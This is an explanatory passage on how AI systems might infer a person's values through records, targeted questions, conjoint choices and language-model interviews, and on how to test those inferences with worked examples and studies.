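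Informants should be able to answer "I don't know", and should otherwise say how likely they are to be right. Their confidence needs checking, because surrogates tend to be overconfident, according to a study covered in Yale Daily News' *Surrogates overly confident of patients' treatment preferences* (2018). One way to check it is to include ten questions that Ben has already answered. If his sister says she is 90% sure of each answer but gets six right, her other answers deserve less weight than her stated confidence suggests.

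When informants disagree, averaging their reports can discard the most useful information. If Ben's colleague calls him ambitious and his sister says he would drop any job for the family, both may be describing what they saw. The useful next step is to find an occasion when his work and family clashed, and ask each of them what he did.

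## Asking the person directed questions

Ben's phone log fits three explanations. He may enjoy his late nights, he may be too impatient to stop scrolling, or he may be lonely. More logs won't show which is right, and his sister can't tell because she isn't there at midnight. But an AI could ask him a question that he would answer differently depending on which explanation is true.

An AI can ask the person directly about whatever is still in doubt. Existing records rarely contain the answer, because people made them for other purposes. But answering takes the person some time, and the question may influence the answer.

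### Which question to ask

Leave lonely Ben aside for now, and suppose the other two accounts are equally likely. An AI has two questions it could put to Ben at noon:

- Question A: "If a lock shut down your phone at midnight, would you keep it switched on?" Impatient Ben says yes with probability 0.9, contented Ben with probability 0.2.
- Question B: "Are you often tired in the morning?" The probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, because both Bens sleep equally little.

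Bayes' rule shows how a yes to question A changes the picture:

P(impatient, given yes) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

To compare the questions before asking either, the AI needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is *entropy*. If one account has probability p and the other 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when the two accounts are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The *expected information* of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

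| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 | 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 |
| P(impatient) after a yes | 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82 | 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.55 |
| P(impatient) after a no | 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.45 = 0.44 |
| Entropy after a yes | 0.684 | 0.994 |
| Entropy after a no | 0.503 | 0.991 |
| Average entropy left | 0.55 × 0.684 + 0.45 × 0.503 = 0.603 | 0.55 × 0.994 + 0.45 × 0.991 = 0.993 |
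| Expected information | 1 − 0.603 ≈ 0.40 bits | 1 − 0.993 ≈ 0.007 bits |

An AI would need more than fifty questions like B to learn as much as it would from one like A. Yet both have a 55% chance of a yes, so how evenly the answers split doesn't show how useful a question is.

The result is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Suppose contented Ben knows that a lock sounds responsible and would say yes with probability 0.7. Question A then yields only about 0.05 bits. Offering to install the lock tonight would probably work better than asking about it, because he would have to live with the lock if he said yes.

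Even an informative question isn't worth asking if no answer would change what the assistant does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses prompts that tie the question to a particular task. One prompt gives a language model several possible profiles of a user, each with its probability, and requests the one question that would best reveal the user's preferences for that task. Another lists individual preferences, each with its own probability, which suits people with an unusual combination of preferences.

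### Choices between options that differ in several ways

The promotion Dev refused would have taken him away from his mother and given him a boss he disliked. Because both would have changed at once, his refusal can't show which mattered. *Conjoint analysis* separates such reasons by having people choose between invented options that combine the features in different ways. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) traces the method to mathematical psychology and credits Green and Srinivasan with popularising it in marketing research. Early studies had people rate full descriptions of the options, but most now use choices, which are closer to real decisions.

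The researcher picks the features, called attributes, and a few possible levels for each. Five attributes with four levels each make 1,024 different jobs and over half a million pairs, so nobody can see them all. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes a typical design, in which the researcher draws the levels at random, so a job near Dev's mother is no more likely to come with a pleasant boss than one far away.

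A common model for analysing such pairwise comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of first − value of second))

For two options, this is the Boltzmann model from earlier with k at 1. The computer looks for the points per feature that best explain the person's choices. Here are invented points for Dev:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Higher (1) | Lower (0) |
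| His mother | Three hours away (0) | Ten minutes away (2) |
| Boss | Pleasant (0.5) | Difficult (0) |
| Total | 1.5 | 2 |

The model predicts that Dev picks job 2 about 62% of the time. In the model, being near his mother counts four times as much as the boss, which no one could infer from the promotion alone.

These points still only measure Dev's preferences about jobs. If closeness to his family also matters a lot when he chooses between flats and between holidays, that is much better evidence of a value. Adding up points also assumes that Dev can trade one thing off against another, so it helps to let him answer "I can't choose". One person rarely makes enough choices to estimate points for many features, so researchers often estimate them using many people's choices together. An individual's points may then partly reflect other people's choices.

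### Questions from a language model

A conjoint study can only find reasons that its designer thought of. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4 write whichever question it judged most informative after each answer, a method they call *generative active task elicitation*. The questions were open-ended, yes-or-no or invented borderline cases for the person to judge.

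The 388 participants spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from the conversation. For comparison, some participants wrote down their preferences instead of being questioned.

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions on all three subjects, though for stealing bread the difference could have been due to chance. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing descriptions, and often less. They also overestimated how much their descriptions covered. Those who had described their taste in articles rated the coverage 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk,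 but then accepted one ending in .edu.

GPT-4 chose these questions by its own judgment, without calculating anything. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combined a language model with the formula for expected information:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article is about science.
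2. A program creates many imaginary readers, each with different points for the ten features.
3. It finds the pair of options, with two features each, whose comparison has the highest expected information.
4. GPT-4 turns the pair into an ordinary question with sample articles.
5. After the answer, the program gives more weight to the imaginary readers who would have chosen the same way, and returns to step 3.

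About 40 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. The combined method predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did when it picked the questions, made the predictions or did both. The language model was still useful, because bare lists of features confused people. People's own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly, partly because a ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than the next, which choices can reveal.

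More recent work needs fewer questions. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the World Values Survey answers of 3,956 people in the US and UK. For a new person, the model picks the question it expects to help most in predicting the target answers, and stops when it expects further questions to help little. On average it stopped after 8 of 131 questions, having achieved 93.5% of the accuracy improvement that all the answers would have given. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, never got above about 42%.

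Eight questions may be enough here because people's answers to this survey are correlated. The main dimension the system found runs from religious and traditional to secular, and one or two questions can place someone on it. On a different survey, about medicine, science and people's beliefs about the world, the system used a quarter of the questions and got only 62.5% of the improvement. In both tests, the system "asked" questions by revealing answers people had already given, so nobody could get bored or be influenced by the previous question.

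### When an hour of questions doesn't help

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested how well GPT-5 could predict people's decisions. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour, asking ten core questions and three to five follow-ups based on each person's answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas in which values conflict, and GPT-5 predicted their answers.

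| What GPT-5 knew | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the core questions | 39.5% |
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| (Most common answer among the others) | 40.7% |

For 26 of the participants, the researchers also tried four fixed follow-up questions, which did about as well as the tailored ones. The sample is small but large enough to make an improvement of more than about three points unlikely.

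To find out why the predictions were wrong, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 go through the transcripts. For 85% of the wrong predictions, it found nothing that favoured the person's answer over the alternatives. In a separate check, it looked for relevant evidence without knowing anyone's answers, and found that the person had said something explicit about the kind of situation in the dilemma in only 9 of 782 cases. The interviews did contain some information about people, since the follow-ups helped GPT-5 guess their Myers-Briggs personality types.

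This result fits the calculation for Ben. The interviewer followed up on whatever was unclear, inconsistent, emotional or characteristic, but didn't choose questions to separate the options in the dilemmas. Li's and Handa's participants, by contrast, answered questions about the same subject that the test covered. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios with the same structure as the decisions to be predicted, and questions about what people did in the past rather than about their ideals. Two of their fixed questions already partly did this, by asking about a forced compromise and about a rule the person had broken, but they didn't improve accuracy either. So the questions probably have to match the decisions closely to help.

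Testing these methods on real people matters because simulations can be unreliable. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that a system combining conversation with questions chosen by calculation gave better investment recommendations within the first few questions, but its users were simulated. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants, the simulation predicted fairly well which methods would work for articles and email addresses, but not for moral questions.

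### Tracing a choice to what the person attends to

If Dev says "family comes first", an interviewer can ask what he pays attention to when he puts family first. Perhaps he looks for signs that his mother needs help but won't ask for it. That answer is more specific than a high score on benevolence, and it suggests what he would do in a new situation.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built an interview around this idea in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define values as criteria people use in choosing that matter to them beyond the choice itself. When someone picks a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, whether it allows the closeness they want from the friendship is a value. The restaurant also has to be open, but that matters only for making the choice.

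In a representative US sample of 500 people, each person picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. GPT-4 then asked them what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the slogan protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so. It used the answers to write a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the person could edit. Participants then read stories written by GPT-4, in which somebody moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The combined judgments form a *moral graph*, which links values to ones that most people consider wiser in a given context.

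The whole process took a median of 15 minutes. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card, including some who began with "Abortion is murder", and 89.1% felt well represented.

For inferring one person's values, the cards are more useful than the graph, which describes a group. But the study measured whether people liked their cards, not whether the cards predict what they choose. GPT-4 writes appealing descriptions, and people sometimes endorse choices they never made ("choice blindness", covered in the next section). Participants were also about as likely to vote that a card suited their request when it was written for a different request (38.3%) as when it was written for the same one (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could also mean that the cards are so agreeable that they suit almost any request.

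### Do people make up their preferences when asked?

Participants told Klingefjord and colleagues that they left the interview with a better idea of what mattered to them. They may have discovered values they already held, or made them up during the interview. The second possibility is the main objection to all these methods.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated the problem in 1971 with pairs of bets. Say one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and the other a 15% chance of $80. Many people choose the safer bet when picking between them, but name a higher price for the riskier one when valuing each separately. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences as they answer, so different ways of asking produce different preferences. In a 2006 book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that choices depend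 on time pressure, task complexity, framing and reference points. The order of questions can change answers too, and so can defaults, as Meta's hidden like counts showed.

A conversation with an AI can shift a person's answers to a values questionnaire. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 US adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything, and the prompt named no values, but people who had chatted afterwards put more weight on personal interests, mostly success and power, than those who had only read. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict who had shifted, so asking people how they found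 the conversation won't reveal whether it changed their answers.

Li and colleagues found no such influence when they compared the judgments of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written their own descriptions. But they compared the share of yes answers in each group, which would miss shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out.

### How serious the problem is

The shift in Rahman's study had almost disappeared by the next task, which suggests that the conversation changed what people were thinking about rather than what they care about in the long run.

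Some reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency. People who slightly prefer one bet will sometimes pick the other, and will sometimes misjudge a price. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) works out what such noise can explain. If a person's preference is stable, they should favour the same bet more than half the time, both when choosing and when pricing. People's choices look largely compatible with this when judged by the average preference in a population, but often don't when each person's own stated price is taken into account. Noise therefore explains part of the problem, but less of it when the aim is to understand one individual.

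Some questions get much more stable answers than others. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people decide which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Each session had 60 cases, including six that were repeated in every session in a different order. In the larger of two studies, with 82 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% in controversial ones.

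Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). These changes don't seem to be accidental, because participants had to confirm each choice and reversed fewer than 2% of them. Changes were more common in cases that people found difficult, where the answer would also be most useful to an AI.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if people construct their preferences, they may build them out of lasting values. If Dev has never thought about moving to Canada, he has to work out an answer on the spot, but he may base it on a concern for his mother that he has had for decades. On this view, if his answers change, the AI has reason to look for lasting values behind them rather than conclude that he has none. On some questions, though, there may be no lasting value behind his answers, and then the AI should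 report that he has no settled view.

### Asking in ways that hold up

The practical remedy is to ask about the same thing in more than one way. An AI can change the order of the options, describe the same outcome as a gain and as a loss, and ask for a choice one time and a rating another. It should avoid preselected answers and allow "I don't know". Asking again a few days later also helps, because the effects of the first conversation should have faded by then.

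For Ben, two independent yeses to questions like A would raise the probability that he is impatient to about 95% (0.81 / 0.85). A yes and a no would lower it to 36% (0.09 / 0.25). But if he remembers his first answer and repeats it, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 82%. So the second question should be about a different situation, such as whether he would pay for a hotel room without Wi-Fi to get a good night's sleep.

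People have less room to make up an answer when the AI asks about a specific event. If it asks Ben, "Is your health important to you?", he may describe the person he would like to be. It could instead ask, "Last Tuesday you were up until two. What did you miss the next day, and would you do it again?" This question is about something that happened, and Ben knows the consequences. The AI should also ask before offering its own interpretation.

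### Using records and questions together

Records and directed questions do different jobs well. Records are good at suggesting what might matter to someone, including things nobody would have thought to ask about. Questions are better at deciding between the possibilities. A sensible procedure is:

1. Search the records for times when the person gave something up, and write down the accounts that would explain each choice.
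2. Ask an open question before mentioning any of these accounts, in case the true one isn't on the list.
3. Estimate from the records how likely each account is.
4. Ask the question on which the accounts disagree most, as long as the answer could change what the assistant does.
5. Update the probabilities, and ask in another form if the matter is still open.

The open question matters because expected information only measures how well a question distinguishes between the explanations already on the list. If the list leaves out the possibility that Ben is lonely, question A will make the AI increasingly confident in one of the other two explanations. Asking Ben what he hopes to find when he opens the app could lead him to mention the friends he misses.

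Good records also make some questions unnecessary. If the alarm clock and the phone in the kitchen already make it 90% likely that Ben is impatient, question A gives the AI only about 0.16 bits instead of 0.40, and the AI might ask about something else.

Values on which a person's records disagree are a good place to start asking questions. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the values that a model inferred from a month of chats correlated with people's questionnaire scores at about 0.58. The model underrated one man's concern for his country's security. One question, such as what he would give up for a stronger army, would do more to clarify how much he values security than another month of chat about food and games.

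An answer shouldn't automatically overrule the records. Suppose the AI asks Dev whether he would have taken the promotion under his old boss, and he says no, because of his mother. If his diary from the week he turned it down is full of complaints about the new boss, the AI has to consider how likely he would be to give the same answer if the boss had been the real reason. After years of telling the story about his mother, he might well believe it himself. It would be more useful to ask about a choice he has no story for yet, such as a job he would enjoy, under a boss he likes, three hours from his mother's house.

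## Testing whether what was inferred is a value

Suppose a model predicts Ana's held-out answers better than the average answer to each question does, and almost as well as she repeats them when asked again. It has learned something about Ana, but perhaps not what she values. She may take the train out of habit, have written her diary during a bad month, or tend to choose high numbers on rating scales.

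A value should last and guide choices across many situations, so there are several ways to tell when an AI has inferred something else.

| What the model may have learned instead | Where its predictions still work | Where they should fail |
|---|---|---|
| A habit | In Ana's usual surroundings | When circumstances change |
| A style of answering | On other questionnaires | On choices that cost her something |
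| A mood | In the same few weeks | Months later |
| What is true of nearly everyone | On most people | When Ana has to pick her own profile out of several |

### New situations

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict how a person's views respond to changed conditions. The 54 participants rated their support for policies on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (rules about what people may build where), and how much various reasons mattered to them. They also said what they would think if the conditions changed, for example if camera operators kept footage for only two days. A chatbot interviewed them about their reasons, and the models based their predictions on these interviews.

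| Basis of the prediction | Current beliefs | Answers under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o, same person's interview on another subject | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o, interview on the same subject | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Best system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

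(The best system differs between the columns. For current beliefs it was one that looked up the most relevant interview answers, and for changed conditions it was Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the second also counts near misses as correct. A fairer measure is how far the best system got from the most common answer's score towards the person's own consistency. It closed 62% of that gap for current beliefs and 38% for changed conditions. These percentages are rough, because only 13 people contributed to the retest figures.

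Longer interviews didn't reliably help. Using the whole interview instead of five answers raised accuracy on current beliefs by about five points, which could be chance, and moved accuracy under changed conditions by less than one point. The models' main mistake was predicting that people wouldn't change their minds. On healthcare, only 49% of GPT-4o's predictions about whether someone's view would change were right, though it usually got the direction right.

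The third row of the table matters most for values. If GPT-4o had learned a value from Ana's views on cameras, it should have predicted her views on zoning better than her demographics did. For current beliefs, it did almost no better than demographics. Newer models may do better, and people's views on cameras and zoning may have little in common. A human who read the same interviews and made the same predictions would provide a useful comparison.

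The test also assumes that people know how they would react. Someone who says that a two-day limit would win them over might still dislike the cameras once the limit was in force. Observing how people respond to real changes avoids this problem, but their response also depends on what they believe about the change. If the clean plane arrives and Ana stays on the train, the AI may be wrong about her values, or she may not believe that the plane is clean. The tester should find out whether she believes it before counting the prediction as a failure.

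### Construct validity

Psychologists call a value a *construct*, meaning something that nobody can observe directly. They judge the *construct validity* of a measure by whether its scores match predictions from the theory of the construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who gave the idea its classic form, described a "nomological net" of laws that connect constructs with each other and with things people can observe.

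For example, if an AI's scores for benevolence really measure benevolence, then across many people they should:

- agree with questionnaire scores for benevolence and with relatives' ratings of it
- tend to be lower for people who put achievement and power first, since those values lie on the other side of the circle
- rise with agreeableness, but not so closely that they measure only the trait
- have little to do with neuroticism, or with how long someone's messages are
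- help predict who gives up time or money for a friend.

A score could pass the first of these checks just because everyone involved relies on the same self-image, but it is less likely to pass all five by accident.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* applies this idea to digital twins. It separates the question of whether a twin arrives at its answers by a process like the person's from the question of whether its scores relate to other measures as people's scores do.

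The twins did poorly on the first question. Their accuracy averaged about 70% over 17 tasks, but they reproduced only 5 to 11 of 16 known effects in human judgment, depending on the model. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but under 10% of the twins did for each of the five models with reported rates. A twin can therefore match many of Ana's answers without reproducing the tendencies behind them, and may mispredict her answer when the question changes.

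Digital twins built from rich or relevant information matched the human links between the Big Five and other measures more closely than twins built from demographics did. But in the twins' answers, over half of the questionnaire items were tied to their trait more strongly or more weakly than in people, often more strongly.

A pattern that fits the theory too neatly is a warning sign. Language models were presumably trained on text about the Schwartz circle, so a twin could produce a perfect circle of values even with no information about Ana. A model like that of Silva, Lo and Lim uses the circle to adjust its predictions, so finding the circle in its output would show only that the adjustment worked.

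When a test of construct validity doesn't find a predicted link, the theory may be wrong rather than the score. For example, Park and colleagues' twins couldn't predict how generous people were in games played for money, but the games may have been a poor test of what people value. All these checks also assess a method across many people, so a valid method can still be wrong about Ana.

For Ana alone, the nearest equivalent is to collect occasions when two of her values conflicted and check whether the inferred ranking predicts which one she gave up. The sacrifice has to be significant for her. A €50 donation, for example, is much stronger evidence of a student's priorities than of a surgeon's. Most people's records will contain only a few such occasions, so this check can expose a bad inference more easily than it can confirm a good one.

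### Asking the person whether the profile fits

Showing Ana a profile of her values is one way to check it, because a value is her own judgment. Her agreement isn't enough to confirm the profile, though, since people also accept profiles that contain no information about them.

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer described how he gave his 39 students a personality test and handed each of them a personality sketch a week later. All the sketches were identical, and most of the statements came from an astrology book. Thirty-four students rated their sketch 4 or 5 out of 5 for revealing their basic characteristics, and on average the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Psychologists call this the *Barnum effect*.

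Some of Forer's statements were about values. Thirty-seven students agreed that they like change and variety, and 28 agreed that security is one of their major goals. At least 26 must have agreed with both, although stimulation and security conflict on the Schwartz circle. Most people want some of each, and the sketch didn't rank the two. So a profile should state priorities, such as "would turn down a safer job to avoid being bored", because Ana can disagree with them.

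People can rate an AI's predictions about them as valid even when the predictions are made up. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues showed 238 people made-up predictions about how they would invest. People who received flattering predictions credited to an AI rated their validity at about 5 out of 7. Crediting the predictions to astrology lowered the rating by 0.66 points, and making them unflattering lowered it by 1.19. High ratings are therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. In *CogniPair* (2025), 20 people watched their own AI twins on simulated speed dates and rated the twins' behaviour 5.6 out of 7 for fidelity. That is well above the neutral point of 4, but their ratings of a stranger's twin would have been a better comparison.

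People's explanations of their choices aren't a safe check either. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people chose the more attractive of two faces in each of 15 rounds. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases (13%), and in at most 26% by any measure, a failure called *choice blindness*. Their reasons for choices they hadn't made were as confident and detailed as their reasons for real ones, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

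The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped people's choices between two AI responses, and people missed 91% of the swaps. People care more about their values than about a stranger's face, and they notice more swaps when the subject is moral or political, but according to research that Wu cites, they still catch only a third to a half of them at the time.

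Wu also cites evidence that swapping people's answers can change their later preferences. Participants carried the swapped preference for a face into later choices, and reversing their political answers shifted how they intended to vote. A wrong profile might change what Ana says next, so she should see it only after she has given all the answers needed for the test.

Ana's objections to the AI's claims about her values deserve more weight than her approval, because people tend to approve of whatever they are shown. If she rejects a flattering claim and can say which message the AI misread, that is good evidence against the claim. Her rejection of an unflattering claim is weaker evidence, because she has a reason to reject it even if it's true.

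### A blind profile test

A better test has Ana pick her profile out of several. Personality researchers have tried this. In *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, Carlson (1983) gave 56 people three sets of scores from a standard personality test, their own and two strangers'. They picked their own 44.6% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, but a control group of 50 saw the same sets, none of which contained their own scores, and still picked the first group's correct profiles 42.0% of the time, because some profiles are more appealing than others.

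In Wyman and Vyse's *Science Versus the Stars* (2008), 52 students tried to tell their own Big Five profile from another student's. Each profile came from the student's own answers three weeks earlier. About 80% chose correctly, according to Neuroskeptic's blog post *Psychology vs Astrology* (2012), which adds that students at one college may be hard to tell apart. People would probably recognize their profile less often if an AI had inferred it from their messages, even if the AI had interpreted the messages well.

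For values, the test could work like this:

1. The AI writes Ana's profile as a list of priorities, leaving out names, places, her job and anything else that would identify her.
2. It writes two more profiles in the same way from the records of strangers of Ana's age, sex and education, and a fourth that describes the average person in that group.
3. An editor who doesn't know whose profile is whose makes them equally long, specific and flattering.
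4. Ana picks the one that fits her best and says how sure she is. The person running the session doesn't know the right answer either.
5. A control participant, similar to Ana but with no profile in the set, makes the same choice.

If Ana picks the average profile, the personal details the AI added have made its description of her worse. If she and the control both pick the profile written for her, it may just be the most attractive of the four.

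One correct pick is weak evidence, since Ana has a 25% chance of guessing right. Suppose she gets five sets, each about a different part of her life, and picks correctly in at least four. She would do this by guessing 1.6% of the time. But if controls choose her profiles 40% of the time, someone with no special knowledge would get at least four right 8.7% of the time, so her result would be much weaker evidence.

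Writing style can also reveal which replies come from the real person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot from ten years of one author's messages and had 20 of the author's friends and colleagues chat with the author and the chatbot at once. The friends and colleagues identified the author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too close to half to rule out guessing. In an earlier study without a chatbot, players relied on writing style and biographical facts as well as personality. The chats were about problems such as getting a baby elephant off a skyscraper, so an impersonator could succeed without knowing much about the author's values. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another study in which training a model on someone's messages captured their everyday style better than looking up relevant messages did, while looking up messages worked better for opinions and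 preferences.

The comparison with human impersonators is worth copying. Ben's sister could write a profile of him in the same format as the AI's, and Ben could pick the one that describes him better without knowing who wrote which. This would still only test whether a profile matches his self-image, so his friends should also pick the one that better fits what they have seen him do.

### Time and reflection

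Most retests happen within a few weeks, which is long enough to expose careless answers but too short to show that a value lasts. A better test repeats the questions after six months or a year. If the person's records already span several years, the AI can instead be given the older ones and tested on the newer ones. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) simulated public figures using the oldest 80% of their interviews and tested the simulations on the newest 20%. Simulations given the older interviews produced answers closer to the real ones than simulations given only the person's name. However, public figures repeat themselves in interviews, and the language model may have been trained on text about them, so private people would be a harder test.

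To test whether a stated value holds up on reflection, the AI gives the person relevant information and asks again. Ben could see a month of his own sleep data, an explanation of how the app picks videos, and the best case for keeping his late nights. If he still says he wants to be asleep by midnight, and repeats it three weeks later, the claim that he values sleep is stronger. Some people should get unrelated information instead, for comparison, because answers also drift without any new reason. Whoever selects the information can steer the result, so two people with opposite views on late nights could each prepare a version. If Ben's answer depends on which version he reads, he doesn't yet have a settled view for the AI to infer.

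### A changed value or a wrong inference

In March, an AI concludes that Chloe values adventure more than security. In October, she turns down a trip and says she wants a quiet life. She may have changed, or the AI may have been wrong in March.

A mismatch in October is usually more likely to come from the AI's mistake than from a real change in the person. Suppose 5% of people reverse such a priority within half a year, and the AI gets it wrong for 30% of people. Then 3.5% of people (0.7 × 0.05) show a mismatch because the AI was right and they later changed, and 28.5% (0.3 × 0.95) show one because the AI was wrong and they didn't change. Real changes therefore account for only about 11% of mismatches.

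To tell which it is in Chloe's case, the tester needs answers from March that the AI never saw.

| Chloe's own answers in March | Her answers in October | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure first | Security first, and again two weeks later | Her values changed |
| Security first | Security first | The AI was wrong in March |
| Adventure first | Adventure first, but she stays at home | Her circumstances changed |
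| Different each time she was asked | Different each time | She has no settled priority |

The difference between March and October also has to be larger than ordinary inconsistency. If scores have a standard deviation of *s* across people, and a retest correlation of *r* over an interval too short for real change, then 95% of differences due to inconsistency alone are smaller than

1.96 × s × √(2(1 − r))

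With *s* at 1 and *r* at 0.8, this is about 1.2 points, so a half-point fall in Chloe's stimulation score would be no reason to think she had changed.

Other evidence can support the conclusion that her values really changed, for example if she had a child in June, her messages and spending shifted at about the same time, and her friends noticed. Her own explanation is weaker evidence, because people easily give reasons for choices they never made.

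An AI that relies on old records may miss the change. In *Psychometric Comparability*, giving the twins the date and details of what was happening in the pandemic barely affected how well they predicted people's answers. HugAgent's models also tended to predict that people's views would stay the same. So the AI should record the dates of the evidence for each inferred value, and ask about the value again after a major event in the person's life.

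### A protocol

1. **State the claim and its rivals.** "Ana cares about nature" is too vague. "Ana would pay €100 more to avoid a polluting flight, even if she weren't afraid of flying" can turn out to be false.

2. **Choose the sample.** Recruit people like the intended users, and include some with unusual values. Use enough of them. If people can really pick the right one of two options 65% of the time, it takes roughly 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from guessing. To judge an inference about one person, collect many decisions from that person.

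3. **Hold out decisions as well as answers.** Include choices that cost something, choices made after the newest record the AI can see, and choices on subjects that the records don't cover. Remove anything that gives the answer away.

4. **Set the baselines.** Compare the AI with the item means, a prediction from demographics, and the same AI working from another person's records. Add a habit baseline, which predicts that people will do what they did last time. Measure retest agreement as well, to show how high a score one could reasonably expect.

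5. **Fix the pass marks before anyone sees the results.** Carlson did this for his test of astrology. Reasonable marks might be that the AI closes half the gap between the best baseline and retest agreement, still beats every baseline on new subjects, and writes profiles that people pick at least 20 percentage points more often than controls do.

6. **Run the tests in the right order.** Lock the AI's predictions away, collect the person's decisions and answers, repeat the questions months later, and only then run the blind profile test.

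7. **Let the AI say it doesn't know.** In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answered only when its confidence was above 75%, a threshold its designers chose to balance accuracy against the number of questions answered. Check that claims made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and report how many questions the AI skipped, since it could score well by answering only the easy ones. It should also decline when the records are silent, when they conflict, or when a rival explanation fits equally well.

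8. **Demand more as the stakes rise.** If acting on a correct inference brings a benefit *B* and acting on a wrong one does harm *H*, acting beats doing nothing only when the probability of being right is above H / (H + B). When the harm is three times the benefit, that is 75%. When it is 99 times the benefit, as it might be for an irreversible medical decision, it is 99%. No result for inferred values comes close to that, so the AI should show its evidence to the person, or to whoever decides on their behalf, and leave the decision to them. Even at lower stakes, if the person can answer and there is time, asking is usually better than acting on a guess.
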